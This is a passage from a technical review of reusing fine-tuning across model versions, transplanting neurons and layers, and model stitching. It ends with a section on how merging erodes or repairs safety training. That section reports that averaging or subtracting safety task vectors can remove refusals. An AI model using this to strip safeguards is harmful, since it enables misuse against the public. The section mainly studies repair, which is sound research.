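| M2 | 19.4 | 26.6 | – | 25.0 | 18.0 | 16.0 | 50.7 |
| M3 | 24.4 | 32.0 | 39.8 | – | 22.6 | 24.0 | 60.4 |
| M4 | 64.5 | 27.5 | 25.9 | 68.6 | – | 72.9 | 75.7 |
| M5 | 65.5 | 19.6 | 17.3 | 70.3 | 77.1 | – | 75.5 |

Transferring the fine-tuning vector from M4 to M5 works better than fine-tuning M5 directly, while a vector from M1 or M2 severely degrades the later models. The number of training steps between two models is a poor measure of how far apart they are. The vector from M2 gives M3 43 percent of the gain from direct fine-tuning, with 329,000 steps between them, while the vector from M3 gives M4 37 percent, with 6,000 steps between them. A short stretch of training on new kinds of data can evidently harm transfer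 as much as a long stretch on the old kind.

Lin and colleagues conclude that stronger base models make better use of transferred fine-tuning. Their comparison can't separate the effect of strength from that of closeness in training, because the two strong checkpoints are also the only pair so few steps apart within the same training stage. Two checkpoints 6,000 steps apart in the first stage would make a fair control.

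The limit also depends on the ability being tested. Adding the task vector of the finished OLMo 2 instruct model to M3 raised its IFEval score from 15.7 to 68.3, not far below the finished model's 75.6. On GSM8K, M3 reached only 40.2, compared with the finished model's 85.3. An extremely early checkpoint gained nothing, and its MMLU score fell from 25 percent, the level of guessing, to 1.4 percent, presumably because it had stopped giving valid answers.

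Jindal and colleagues applied Qwen 2's fine-tuning to the Qwen 2.5 base, both at 1.5 billion weights. The newer base gained only 0.1 points, compared with 2.4 from its own fine-tuning. The researchers suspect the models' small size is the reason. But a short task vector would also have little effect, good or bad, if the two bases had no common ancestor. Comparing the base weights would help settle which explanation is right.

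### Does low loss between the bases predict success?

Lin and colleagues say that transfer works best when the two bases are linearly connected. They infer this from the transfer scores and don't report the loss along the line between the bases, so their experiment can't test the claim. The scores also suggest that linear connection isn't a complete explanation. Adding M3's vector raises M4's score by 4.1 points, while adding M4's vector lowers M3's score by 1.8, even though the loss barrier between two models is the same in both directions.

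The prediction can fail, as it does for the small network A. Rescaling its first unit to weights of 2 and ½ made the task vector overshoot, giving 10 instead of 6 at x = 2. Yet the midpoint between the original and rescaled versions returns 2.25 instead of 2, so the barrier is only about 0.03. The barrier is measured along the line between the bases, and the transferred model isn't on that line.

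A more relevant quantity is the loss on the fine-tuning task, L. If fine-tuning was thorough and c is small, the curvature approximation used for model soups gives

L(θ₀* + c) ≈ L(θ₀*) + ½cᵀHc

where H is the Hessian at the old fine-tuned model. The base can move a long way in directions where this loss is flat, and only a little where it is steep. The practical test is to measure the task loss between the old fine-tuned model and the transferred one.

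Models trained from the same base can still end up with very different weights. In *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training*, Wang (2026) found that eight instruct models had cosine similarities of about 0.99 or more with their bases. Qwen2.5-Coder and Qwen2.5-Math, which went through long further pretraining from Qwen2.5, had similarities of only 0.53 to 0.75. When Wang interpolated the 1.5B versions with their base, the loss rose by 6.7 to 7.8, enough to multiply perplexity by at least 800. Those figures may exaggerate the barrier, because Wang interpolated the transformer blocks but apparently kept the specialist's input and output layers throughout. If so, the model at the base end of the interpolation was a hybrid, not the real base. Wang did not try to transfer any fine-tuning to these models.

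### Current models that generate text differently

The most demanding recent test involves diffusion language models, which fill in masked words in a flexible order instead of writing from left to right. Developers often make them by further training an ordinary base model, sometimes on hundreds of billions of tokens. In *Enhancing Diffusion Language Models with Autoregressive Post-Training Weights*, Qin, Abdelraheem and colleagues (2026) added the ordinary model's task vector to the diffusion base. They used one benchmark per model family to choose the vector's coefficient.

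| Source and target | Benchmark | Target before | After transfer | Official post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B to Dream-7B | IFEval | 49.7 | 59.2 | 63.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to DiffuCoder | HumanEval+ | 61.6 | 60.4 | 65.9 |
| Qwen3-8B to DreamReasoner-8B | AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 5.8 | 21.2 | 71.7 |
| Ministral-3-3B to Nemotron-LD-3B | GSM8K | 59.1 | 88.1 | 89.2 |
| Ministral-3-3B to Nemotron-LD-3B | MATH-500 | 40.0 | 52.6 | 76.8 |

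Fine-tuning clearly still transfers after the conversion, but it recovers much less of the harder reasoning, and DiffuCoder hardly benefits. Mixing the transferred model with the officially post-trained one was more reliable. For Dream-7B, the mixed model scored 72.8 on IFEval, higher than either model alone.

In a controlled experiment, Qin and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Dream-7B on the same 100,000 mathematics examples. The two task vectors had a cosine similarity of only 0.009, yet the one from Qwen2.5-7B still worked in Dream-7B, a diffusion model. Transfer therefore requires only that the old change still has its effect in the new base, and not, as Lin and colleagues had supposed, that fine-tuning changes both bases in the same way.

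Transfer in the reverse direction failed, as Dream's task vector lowered Qwen2.5-7B's GSM8K score from 62.5 to 56.0. Qin and colleagues suggest that a later model keeps much of what the earlier fine-tuning relied on, while later fine-tuning may rely on features the earlier model lacks. That would also explain the asymmetry between M3 and M4. It can't be a strict rule, because Llama 3.0 benefited greatly from Llama 3.1's fine-tuning.

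### As a starting point for further fine-tuning

Even a failed transfer may be a useful starting point for further training. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned each of their transferred OLMo models again on the same mathematics data. M5 with M1's vector rose from 19.6 to 78.6 percent on GSM8K, compared with 75.5 percent from fine-tuning M5 directly. The transferred models also improved faster, so someone who already has the old task vector can stop training earlier.

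The higher final scores are less convincing because each run of 30,000 steps covered the data about once, so the transferred model had in effect trained on it twice and the baseline only once. Training the baseline for a second round would show whether the transfer itself helps. On two other sets of mathematics problems, the retrained M5 with M4's vector did no better overall than the directly fine-tuned M5, scoring 46.4 against 48.5 on one set and 82.1 against 81.8 on the other.

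Starting from old fine-tuned weights can also work worse than starting fresh. *Heirloom* (2026) studies adapters, small sets of added weights that personalize a model on a phone. One upgrade changed both the base weights and the way the model encodes word positions. After fine-tuning on up to 100 labeled examples, the reused adapter reached 26.2 percent accuracy, less than a new one trained the same way. In an upgrade of Microsoft's Phi model, only some parts of the old adapter still fitted. Copying them raised accuracy by 0.3 points, to 16.8 points below that of the vendor's own adapter.

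## Can single neurons or whole layers be transplanted?

A transplant completely overwrites a few of a network's weights and leaves the rest unchanged, whereas adding a task vector slightly changes most of them. The transplanted part may therefore not work with the rest of the recipient, though this is less likely when donor and recipient share a base model. Training the combined network afterwards can raise its score even if the transplant failed, so the score before that training is the fairest measure of the transplant's effect.

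### Filling a pruned network with another network's neurons

A neuron is another name for a hidden unit. Öz, Kiefer and colleagues (2025), in *Model Fusion via Neuron Transplantation*, combined image classifiers that shared neither a base model nor a random start. Their method relies on the fact that a trained network can lose many of its neurons without much harm, which leaves room for neurons from other networks:

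1. Train k networks from different random weights on the same data.
2. Place them side by side in one network that is k times as wide. Set the weights between different networks' neurons to zero, and average the output layers.
3. In each hidden layer, delete the neurons with the smallest weights until the layer is back to its original size.
4. Fine-tune the result on the full dataset.

After step 2, the wide network is an ensemble stored as a single model. The table shows what happens after that step for small networks that read photographed house numbers and have three hidden layers of 512 neurons. The figures are accuracies in percent, averaged over five repetitions.

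| Networks combined | Best single network | Ensemble | Right after the transplant | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82.57 | 84.61 | 77.88 | 84.37 |
| 4 | 82.92 | 85.85 | 62.86 | 84.67 |
| 8 | 83.18 | 86.43 | 34.59 | 84.77 |
| 16 | 83.19 | 86.82 | 20.90 | 84.48 |

The initial loss comes from pruning, not from incompatibility between the networks. Since the weights between the networks start at zero, each transplanted neuron still receives signals only from its original network. Two combined networks therefore start as an ensemble of two half-sized ones. With 16 networks, each keeps about 32 neurons per layer, too few to work well.

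Fusing a network with itself shows the effect of pruning alone, because the method deletes the weaker half of the neurons and duplicates the stronger half. This cut accuracy from 83.02 to 67.63 percent. One epoch of fine-tuning restored the lost accuracy, but the copy had no new neurons to add.

Much of the final accuracy comes from fine-tuning. For ResNet18 on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, the best single network reached 63.94 percent. Accuracy fell to 1.06 percent after the transplant, about the level of guessing, and fine-tuning then raised it to 74.12 percent, compared with 69.72 percent for the ensemble. But the fine-tuning lasted 100 epochs and began at twice the highest learning rate of the original training, so it was closer to retraining the network.

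Three ways of fusing VGG11 networks on the same data also reached almost the same accuracy after fine-tuning. Plain averaging rose from 13.5 to 60.2 percent, optimal-transport fusion from 32.3 to 60.8, and transplantation from 36.0 to 60.5. The transplant's advantage was speed, as it had reached 59.3 percent after three epochs, while the plain average was still at 15.5.

An experiment by Öz and colleagues gives better evidence that the transplanted neurons contribute something. They varied the share of neurons that came from the second house-number network and fine-tuned each mixture for three epochs. Accuracy peaked when half the neurons came from each network, so extra training does not explain all of the gain. Narrow networks benefited slightly more than wide ones, whereas weight matching works better in wide networks.

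### How many neurons recur between training runs?

The method of Öz and colleagues initially keeps each neuron connected only to neurons from its own network. Copying a single neuron into a separately trained network is riskier, because the neuron will receive whatever signals the recipient has in the same input positions. The copy is most likely to work if the recipient already has similar neurons.

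Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, measured how often this happens under favorable conditions. They compared five GPT-2 models with the same architecture and training data but different random starts. For every neuron in one model, they found the neuron in each of the others whose activations had the highest correlation with its own over 100 million tokens. They then subtracted the correlation that a randomly rotated layer would give, and counted a neuron as universal if the average excess was above 0.5.

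Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT-2 Medium (1.3 percent) passed the threshold. The share was similar for Pythia-160M and about 4.2 percent for GPT-2 Small. The threshold is arbitrary, as Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge, but the neurons above it usually have clear roles. Some respond to one letter of the alphabet, to a comma just before the current word, or to medical text. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) reports that removing universal neurons, though they are rare, significantly raises the loss.

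Models can learn similar things even when few neurons recur across them. Gurnee and colleagues cite earlier work by Yixuan Li and others, who found that separately trained networks learn the same low-dimensional subspaces but use different basis vectors. In other words, they spread similar features differently over their neurons, as the separately pretrained CLIP models appear to do.

Larger models have more recurring neurons, but these make up a smaller share of the total. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, compared language models from different families, with up to 30 billion weights. They counted pairs of neurons in which each was the other's best match. If N is the number of neurons in a model, the number of pairs grows roughly as

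N^α, with α between 0.5 and 0.7

Their language models ranged from about 40,000 neurons to 2 million. At α = 0.6, the number of pairs rose about tenfold from the smallest model to the largest, while their share of all neurons fell to about a fifth of its initial value. Untrained networks gave few matches and no such trend. The counts can't be compared with those of Gurnee and colleagues, because a best match can still be a poor one.

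Dravid and colleagues explain the shrinking share by features competing for neurons. The most useful features get neurons of their own, so those neurons look alike in different models. The many less useful features share neurons, in combinations that differ from model to model.

This limits what copying single neurons between unrelated networks can achieve. A neuron that recurs across networks should be the easiest to move, but the recipient already has one like it. A neuron without a counterpart could add something new, but it probably reads and writes a mixture of features specific to its own network. Attention heads seem to have a similar problem. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) found that heads in the middle layers differ most between training runs, while the residual stream is much more stable.

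### Copying neurons between agents with the same base

*ARM* avoids this difficulty by using donors fine-tuned from one base model, whose neurons still occupy matching positions. It trains nothing afterwards. In the main experiment, the donors are three versions of Qwen3-8B that specialize in customer service, office software, and shopping and operating-system tasks. The method has four steps:

1. Merge the specialists by several standard methods, including averaging, task arithmetic and TIES.
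2. Run recorded agent sessions through each model. In every layer, list the neurons that respond most strongly while the model writes a tool call, an action or a final answer.
3. Choose the merged model whose lists overlap most with those of the specialists.
4. For each benchmark on which that model is still weak, copy in the neurons on the relevant specialist's list. Skip any neuron that the merged model uses strongly on another benchmark.

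Copying a neuron means copying its input weights, bias and output weights. For three of the benchmarks, each set of copied neurons is about 2 to 3 percent of the total. In the Qwen3-8B experiment, the plain average was chosen in step 3. The table gives scores in percent and includes the best score among the three specialists on each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Best specialist | Plain average | After copying neurons |
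|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench (customer service) | 43.8 | 19.1 | 28.5 |
| OfficeBench (office software) | 37.5 | 49.8 | 44.9 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 64.8 | 63.8 | 62.9 |
| Operating system | 29.2 | 27.1 | 35.4 |
| DB-bench (databases) | 45.7 | 44.7 | 47.7 |
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 44.0 | 46.0 | 48.0 |
| Mean | 44.2 | 41.8 | 44.6 |

Copying the neurons recovered 38 percent of what averaging had lost on τ-bench. The protection in step 4 was incomplete, since the OfficeBench score fell by 4.9 points, or about five of its 106 tasks. With specialists based on Qwen2.5-7B, the mean score rose from 43.5 to 45.7, but the operating-system score fell from 31.9 to 28.5. Protection still seems to help overall, because scores dropped faster without it as the number of copied neurons grew.

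These gains are weak evidence about rejection, because the donors and recipient are so closely related. In the plain average, each neuron's weights are the base model's plus a third of each specialist's change. Replacing a neuron with one specialist's version restores that specialist's full change and removes the other two. ARM is therefore a selective form of merging. Copying the same number of randomly chosen neurons would show how much selecting them by activation contributes.

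### Joining two networks with a trained map

Whole layers can work across unrelated networks if a small trained map translates between them. This is model stitching, which *Latent Communication in Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) traces to work by Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi in 2015. The front layers of network A process the input, a stitching layer S converts their output, and the back layers of network B produce the answer:

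stitched(x) = back_B(S(front_A(x)))

The weights of A and B stay fixed, and only S is trained. For image networks, S is often a 1×1 convolution, which multiplies the signals at each image position by the same matrix. The stitched network's score is meaningless before this training, because an untrained S scrambles the signals it passes on.

There are two ways to fit S. Task-loss matching trains S so that the stitched network gives correct answers. Direct matching instead fits S, usually by least squares, to make S(front_A(x)) as close as possible to the signals that B's own front layers produce for the same x.

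In *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021), Csiszárik and colleagues stitched together networks with the same architecture but different random starts. A single affine map (a matrix and an offset) was enough for surprisingly high accuracy. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) describes further work in which networks trained on the same task under different settings also lost little performance when stitched. So when a layer transplanted between such networks fails, it is largely because the networks use different coordinates, which a linear map can correct.

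A stitched network can succeed even when the two original networks have not learned similar representations, although researchers also took these results to mean that good networks do. *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (2021) joined the front of an untrained ResNet-18 to the back of a trained one. Stitching at the early layers reduced accuracy only slightly, because the untrained layers kept enough information about the image for the later layers to use.

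Layers at very different depths can be stitched too. *Model Stitching* (2023) suggests that this works because the map may only need to pass on the information that determines the image's class. Suppose that B's layer stores an animal's species and color as two unrelated numbers, each 1 or −1, and B's later layers use only the species. If A's layer has kept only the species s, mapping s to (s, 0) makes the stitched network perfectly accurate even though the color is gone. Direct matching would reveal the difference, because no map can recover the color and so half the variance in B's layer would remain unexplained.

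With more flexible maps, successful stitching is even weaker evidence that two networks have similar representations, because a nonlinear map can do part of the computation itself. Traft (2026), in *Bridging Large Gaps in Neural Network Representations with Model Stitching*, used nonlinear maps to connect the front of a ResNet-50 to the back of Swin-Tiny, an image transformer, and the combined network came close to the original models' accuracy on ImageNet. This is still encouraging for anyone who wants to reuse parts of trained networks.

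### Copying layers between related language models

Models with a shared base may not need a stitching layer. *Layer Swapping for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer in Large Language Models* (2024) describes a model that takes its top and bottom layers from a version fine-tuned on a target language and its middle layers from one fine-tuned on mathematics in English, with no further training. The design includes a few averaged layers at the joins, but they gave no statistically significant benefit. The paper attributes the lack of benefit to short fine-tuning, which had not moved the two models' internal signals far apart.

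*Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) swapped layers between two 64-layer models to find out which layers control a behavior. Both models were trained with reinforcement learning on code, but they differ in how often their programs give wrong answers and how often they exceed their time or memory limits. The models presumably share a base, since the study also extrapolates between their weights. Swapping the middle 32 layers reproduced nearly the whole difference in behavior, and swapping eight of those reproduced part of it. Yet training had changed the weights by similar amounts at almost every depth, so the size of a change poorly predicted its effect on behavior.

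The evidence from copying smaller pieces is weaker. In *Beyond Learning*, Yoon, Yoo and colleagues (2026) copied individual weight matrices, without any training, between Phi-3-mini and its update Phi-3.5-mini, and between Gemma-2-2B and its instruction-tuned version. They chose the matrices whose average output size differed most between the two models, and always copied from the model that did better on their mathematics test to the one that did worse.

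Yoon and colleagues report improvements of up to 2.33 times the recipient's score and "recovery" of up to 300 percent of the gap to the donor. The 300 percent figure comes from a test in which the recipient rose from three correct answers to six, when the donor had four. Answers in that test were limited to 32 tokens, which leaves little room to solve a problem step by step. Each test had only 50 questions. For each answer length, the researchers tried copying five different numbers of matrices and chose the best result using those same questions. The gains ranged from zero to five questions.

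The results also don't show that mathematical ability is concentrated in a few places. The largest improvement for the Phi models, from 16 to 26 percent, came from copying 64 matrices, half of those available. For Gemma, copying 64 of 182 matrices, about a third, produced the 2.33-fold improvement and closed a third of the gap between recipient and donor, as one might expect if the ability were spread evenly.

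In *Neural Organ Transplantation (NOT)*, Al-Zuraiqi (2026) also begins with a shared base. He takes three middle layers from a pretrained model and trains them on a new domain between that model's embedding and output layers. The trained layers then replace three layers in another copy of the model. In the version he recommends, he trains them again for three to five epochs, together with the layer on each side.

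His tests of different positions measure perplexity only after this last stage, so they don't show how well the layers worked when first inserted. The figures are also implausible. TinyLlama reaches a perplexity of 1.00, which would mean predicting every token with near certainty. He gives its perplexity before any adaptation as 1,493, whereas *No Free Swap* (Garcia, 2026), a study of redundant layers, reports 12.12 for the slightly larger Pythia-1.4B on the same kind of text. Al-Zuraiqi also reports that ordinary fine-tuning nearly doubles GPT-2's perplexity. The evaluation therefore appears faulty, and the reported advantage over LoRA is not reliable evidence that layers can be transplanted.

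### Parts that need their partners

Layers can fail to transfer between models that appear to share a base if the models have trained separately for long enough. *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* (2026) compares two ways of training French encoders, which are models that represent text instead of continuing it. One encoder continued training to predict masked words, while the other spent part of its training predicting the next word. The second did better, and the improvement depended on its low layers. Freezing them during next-word training lowered the F1 score, a measure of accuracy, from 61.6 to 59.3, while freezing the middle layers lowered it only to 61.2.

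Yet copying those low layers into the first encoder gave worse results than either original. After the copy, only a simple classifier that read the encoder's output was trained. The paper's explanation is that the recipient's middle and upper layers had adapted to its own low layers. So a model may need a layer to learn an ability, but copying that layer into another model does not necessarily transfer the ability.

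*What Survives the Reset* (2026) shows more precisely what a transplanted part may lack. The donor had trained on 100 million words of English, and the recipient had random weights. The transplanted parts were attention heads that together copy repeated text. Two previous-token heads give each position information about the word before it. Four induction heads use this information to find an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict the word that followed it. The table shows the share of the full donor's head start that each set of parts preserved.

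| Parts copied into the random network | Head start preserved (%) |
|---|---|
| Layer 0 (the first layer) | 14 |
| Two previous-token heads | 31 |
| Four induction heads | 19 |
| All six heads | 15 |
| Layer 0 and two previous-token heads | 64 |
| Layer 0 and all six heads | 79 |
| Layer 0 and six random heads from the same layers | 37 |

The six heads and layer 0 each preserve little on their own, but together they preserve far more than the sum of the two. The heads need something fairly simple from layer 0. When the researchers replaced the output of its feed-forward part with a constant, the average of that output over ordinary text, both kinds of head and most of the copying still worked. Setting the output to zero stopped the heads from working. A part can therefore fail in a new network because a constant offset is missing, even though its own weights are intact.

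The head start presumably refers to later pretraining, for which the donor's English training was preparation. If so, the percentages measure how useful the parts are for further learning, not how well the combined network works when first assembled.

### Layers that can replace each other but cannot be averaged

Copying one layer's weights over another's can disrupt a network much less than averaging the two, as Garcia showed within a single network, GPT-2 Medium. He measured the effect as the KL divergence between the model's next-word probabilities before and after each change, which is zero if the probabilities stay the same. For layers 4 and 5, the most similar pair, copying gave a divergence of 0.036 in the worse of the two directions. Replacing both layers with their average gave 1.85, about 51 times as large. He did no further training after either change.

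The table compares the effects on perplexity, which was 19.19 for the unmodified model. The last row refers to the most similar adjacent pair.

| Change | Increase in perplexity (%) |
|---|---|
| Delete layer 5 | 5.1 |
| Use layer 5's weights in both positions | 5.5 |
| Use layer 4's weights in both positions | 6.6 |
| Merge two adjacent layers by averaging | 677 |

The second and third rows show that the network can use the same weights twice, so an inability to do this doesn't explain why averaging fails. A more likely explanation is that the order of hidden units is arbitrary. Averaging combines neurons and heads that happen to have the same position, as in the two networks that compute |x|. A copied layer keeps each neuron together with its input and output weights, so the order of neurons inside the layer doesn't matter. Both layers also read from and write to the same residual stream,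 so their coordinates outside the layer match.

The averaged layer must be adding harmful signals, because cancellation alone would not do this much damage. If the two layers merely cancelled out, the result should resemble deleting both, and deleting layers 6 and 8 raised perplexity by only 19 percent. Garcia attributes the failure to a loss barrier between two sets of weights that compute nearly the same function. Matching the neurons and heads of the two layers before averaging them would show how much of the barrier comes from differences in their order.

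But the layers may not compute the same function. Deleting layer 5 does slightly less harm than replacing it with layer 4, so layer 4 contributes nothing useful in that position. Garcia's low divergence may mainly show that the network can tolerate a disturbance there. He also replaced single attention heads in five pairs of similar layers, and all 80 replacements gave a divergence below 0.005. With changes this small, it is hard to tell whether the heads are compatible or just unimportant.

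*Language, Not Code Abstraction* has the same problem. Copying single blocks between small language models almost never changed the benchmark result. The copying procedure worked, since moving all 12 blocks and the embeddings reproduced the donor. Deleting each block or filling it with random weights would show whether the benchmark result depends on any single block enough to reveal a failed transplant.

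Layers are also less replaceable in some models than in others. In GPT-2 Medium, 18 of the 276 possible pairs of layers had a divergence below 0.05, but the divergence exceeded 2 for every pair that included the first or last layer. In Pythia-1.4B, Garcia tested 66 pairs of nearby layers and found none below 0.05.

He also tried exchanging two layers, so that both still run but in the opposite order. This was never more disruptive than replacing one with the other, and in Qwen3-8B it was a much better way to choose which layers to delete. Deleting three layers chosen by the exchange test raised perplexity by about 10 percent, compared with 48 percent for three chosen by the replacement test.

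## What happens to safety training when models are merged?

Developers usually add safety training after pretraining, teaching a model to refuse harmful requests and to prefer answers that people rate highly. Like any other fine-tuning, this produces a task vector, which a merge can shrink or overwrite.

In *Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch* (2024), Hasan Hammoud and colleagues found that merging a misaligned model with safe ones can make the result unsafe, and that merging ordinary specialist models into a safe model can make it refuse fewer harmful requests. They gave each model a fixed set of harmful prompts and had a classifier, Llama Guard, judge the answers. As a remedy, they generated safety examples and used them to choose the merging proportions, but users have to repeat this process for every merge.

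Merging can weaken refusals even if none of the merged models is harmful. Suppose four models are fine-tuned from one base model and only one has had safety training, with task vector s. A plain average of their weights contains only s/4. If all four are instead fine-tuned from a model that already had the safety training, the average keeps all of s, minus whatever damage the later fine-tuning did.

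*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) reports the effect of shrinking s by averaging each of two instruction-tuned models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-2.5-7B, with its own base model in proportions from 10 to 90 percent. Averaging weakened the models' restraint, and their scores on ToxiGen, a test of toxic text, fell toward the level of the base models. Scores on WMDP, which tests hazardous knowledge the models already had, hardly changed, and Qwen's stayed between 60 and 62 percent.

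Such a mixture could be less safe than the base model, which is already public, although the paper argues that it must be at least as safe. The base model is bad at following instructions, and a mixture could regain that ability before it regains the refusals. It would then be more useful to someone with harmful aims than either original model.

Merging can also improve safety when some of the merged models were trained for it. *Mix Data or Merge Models?* reports that merging models trained on different safety data improved safety by up to 10 percent across six languages, compared with training on mixed data, though not with every merging method. In *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs*, Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues found that interpolating between the task vectors of a specialist and a safety-trained model produced safer specialists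 that kept their skills. Subtracting a task vector can also help, and it made GPT-2's text less toxic. But Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, point out that subtracting a safety vector can remove safety training, just as adding one can instill it.

### Refusal survives and judgment doesn't

"Safety" covers several abilities, and a merge may keep one and lose another. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two copies of Gemma-3-1B-IT, a small instruction-tuned model. They trained one on about 9,000 examples from the CARES dataset to grade medical prompts on a four-level scale of harm. They trained the other on about 262,000 examples from WildJailbreak to refuse harmful requests, including disguised ones, while still answering harmless ones. Both runs updated all the weights, with the same learning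 rate and number of epochs.

The team then merged the two models, giving each equal weight. SLERP, one of the four methods, follows an arc between the models instead of a straight line, but the models were so close together that it gave almost the same result as averaging. The table shows percentages.

| Model | Correct harm level | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
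| Original model | 0.3 | 28.7 | 92.9 |
| Trained to grade harm | 77.0 | 0.8 | 100.0 |
| Trained to refuse | 0.8 | 88.0 | 73.8 |
| Plain average | 12.7 | 81.1 | 81.0 |
| SLERP | 12.9 | 81.2 | 80.5 |
| TIES | 0.6 | 82.2 | 74.3 |
| DARE with TIES | 0.8 | 85.3 | 72.9 |

Every merge preserved refusal but not grading. The plain average was better than the model trained to refuse in one respect, because it answered more of the harmless prompts.

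The two task vectors were nearly orthogonal rather than opposed (cosine similarity 0.011). But in every layer the refusal vector was four to five times as long as the other, with lengths of 0.84 to 1.41 compared with 0.20 to 0.35.

A simple example shows how the size of the changes alone can decide the outcome. Suppose a network gives the kind of reply with the highest score, and an ordinary answer always scores 0.7. Refusal training adds 4 to the score for refusing, and grading training adds 1 to the score for giving a harm level. The two changes are orthogonal because they affect different scores.

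| Model | Refuse | Give a harm level | Ordinary answer | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to refuse | 4 | 0 | 0.7 | refusal |
| Trained to grade | 0 | 1 | 0.7 | harm level |
| Average | 2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | refusal |
| Average, with refusal training scaled down to 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 | ordinary answer |

Averaging halves both changes, and only the larger one is still strong enough to determine the model's answer. Making the two changes equal in size doesn't restore grading either, because half of each is too weak to override an ordinary answer.

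TIES also favors the larger vector, because it gives each merged parameter the sign of the larger change. The refusal vector determined the sign in 73.5 percent of conflicts. Trimming should favor neither vector, because TIES normally trims each task vector separately, although Choudhary and colleagues say that trimming also favors the larger one.

To separate the effect of size from that of the amount of data, they retrained the refusal model on only 9,000 examples. The share of its weights that changed by more than 0.002 fell from 0.10 to 0.002 percent. This share counts large entries and doesn't measure the vector's length, so it is unclear how much imbalance remained. The retrained model refused 77.0 percent of harmful prompts. The plain average refused 58.8 percent and graded 10.5 percent correctly, no better than before. DARE with TIES graded 20.0 percent correctly but refused only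 29.2 percent, about the same as the original model, so it had lost nearly all the effect of the refusal training.

The rerun is therefore evidence that size is not the whole explanation. A more direct test would be to scale the original refusal vector down to the length of the grading vector, without retraining. The team proposes this test but did not run it.

The scoring may also exaggerate the loss of judgment. Guessing among four equally common levels would give 25 percent, so scores below 1 percent suggest that the models mostly did not state a level. A merged model that refuses a prompt may still represent how harmful the prompt is. Comparing the probabilities it gives to the four levels would show whether it can still judge harm despite refusing. The grading model refused only 0.8 percent of harmful requests, but it may have graded the rest rather than helped with them.

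The two kinds of training thus teach different replies to similar prompts. Weight disentanglement assumes that each task has its own inputs, which is not true here. The experiment covers only one small model and one pair of goals, so it shows that this kind of collapse can happen but not how often.

### Repairing only some layers

Fine-tuning can erode a model's safety before any merge. In *SafeMERGE*, Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on the mathematics problems in GSM8K, which contain nothing harmful. The model's rate of harmful answers on DirectHarm, a set of harmful requests, rose from 5.0 to 27.8 percent.

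Their repair uses a second LoRA version of the same model, trained on up to 2,500 harmful prompts paired with safe answers. It mixes this version into the specialist only where a test suggests that safety has suffered:

1. For each weight matrix, subtract the base model's weights from the instruction-tuned model's to get V, and compute C = VVᵀ/‖V‖.
2. Compute the cosine similarity between the specialist's update Δ and CΔ, which emphasizes the output directions that instruction tuning changed most.
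3. If the similarity is below a threshold, usually 0.6 to 0.8, replace Δ with a mixture of about 70 to 80 percent Δ and 20 to 30 percent of the safe model's update.
4. Leave the other matrices alone.

The table compares the result with SafeInstruct, which adds safety examples to the specialist's training data instead. Each cell gives accuracy on GSM8K, followed by the share of harmful answers on DirectHarm, both in percent.

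| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | SafeInstruct | SafeMERGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 22.7 / 5.0 | 27.4 / 27.8 | 26.0 / 7.5 | 27.0 / 7.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 73.8 / 11.3 | 78.2 / 28.3 | 77.4 / 12.5 | 78.5 / 8.8 |
| Qwen-2-7B-Instruct | 58.4 / 18.2 | 70.1 / 25.3 | 72.7 / 13.7 | 72.9 / 8.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 54.6 / 14.2 | 77.0 / 22.1 | 77.8 / 12.5 | 78.4 / 10.1 |

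SafeMERGE removes most of the harmful answers while preserving the model's mathematical ability. SafeInstruct comes fairly close, but it must be applied during the original fine-tuning, whereas SafeMERGE can repair a model that has already been fine-tuned. RESTA, which subtracts a task vector associated with harmful answers, did worse. It reduced Llama 2's rate of harmful answers after medical fine-tuning from 12.5 to 5.8 percent, but it also cut the model's medical accuracy from 72.6 to 57.1 percent, close to the 55.2 percent it had before fine-tuning.

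The test in step 2 can identify updates that write in unusual directions, but not updates that reverse the safety training. Reversing the sign of Δ also reverses CΔ, so the cosine stays the same. For example, let V be the matrix with 1 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere, so that C = V. An update of −V would undo the safety training exactly, yet CΔ is also −V, so the cosine is 1, the best possible score. V also contains everything else that instruction tuning taught, such as how to format an answer.

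The good results may come mainly from mixing in the safe model, with the choice of layers mattering less. Djuhera and colleagues found that merging as few as eight matrices already reduced harmful answers substantially. They also tried choosing layers by the distance between weights, but this cut Llama 3.1's GSM8K score to 42.1, far below the 73.8 it scored before fine-tuning. That makes the method a doubtful baseline, and choosing the same number of layers at random would be a better control.

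The method also requires training a safe model, though the same one can serve several specialists. The threshold and the mixing proportions need tuning, and the team tuned them on the same tests whose results they report, so the figures are somewhat optimistic. Raising the threshold brings more layers into the merge, which improves safety but reduces the specialist's skill. Mixing with TIES often undid the fine-tuning, and Qwen-2.5's GSM8K score fell to 56.7. The tests used only direct requests, so they do not show how the repaired models respond to disguised ones.

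### Averaging around preference training

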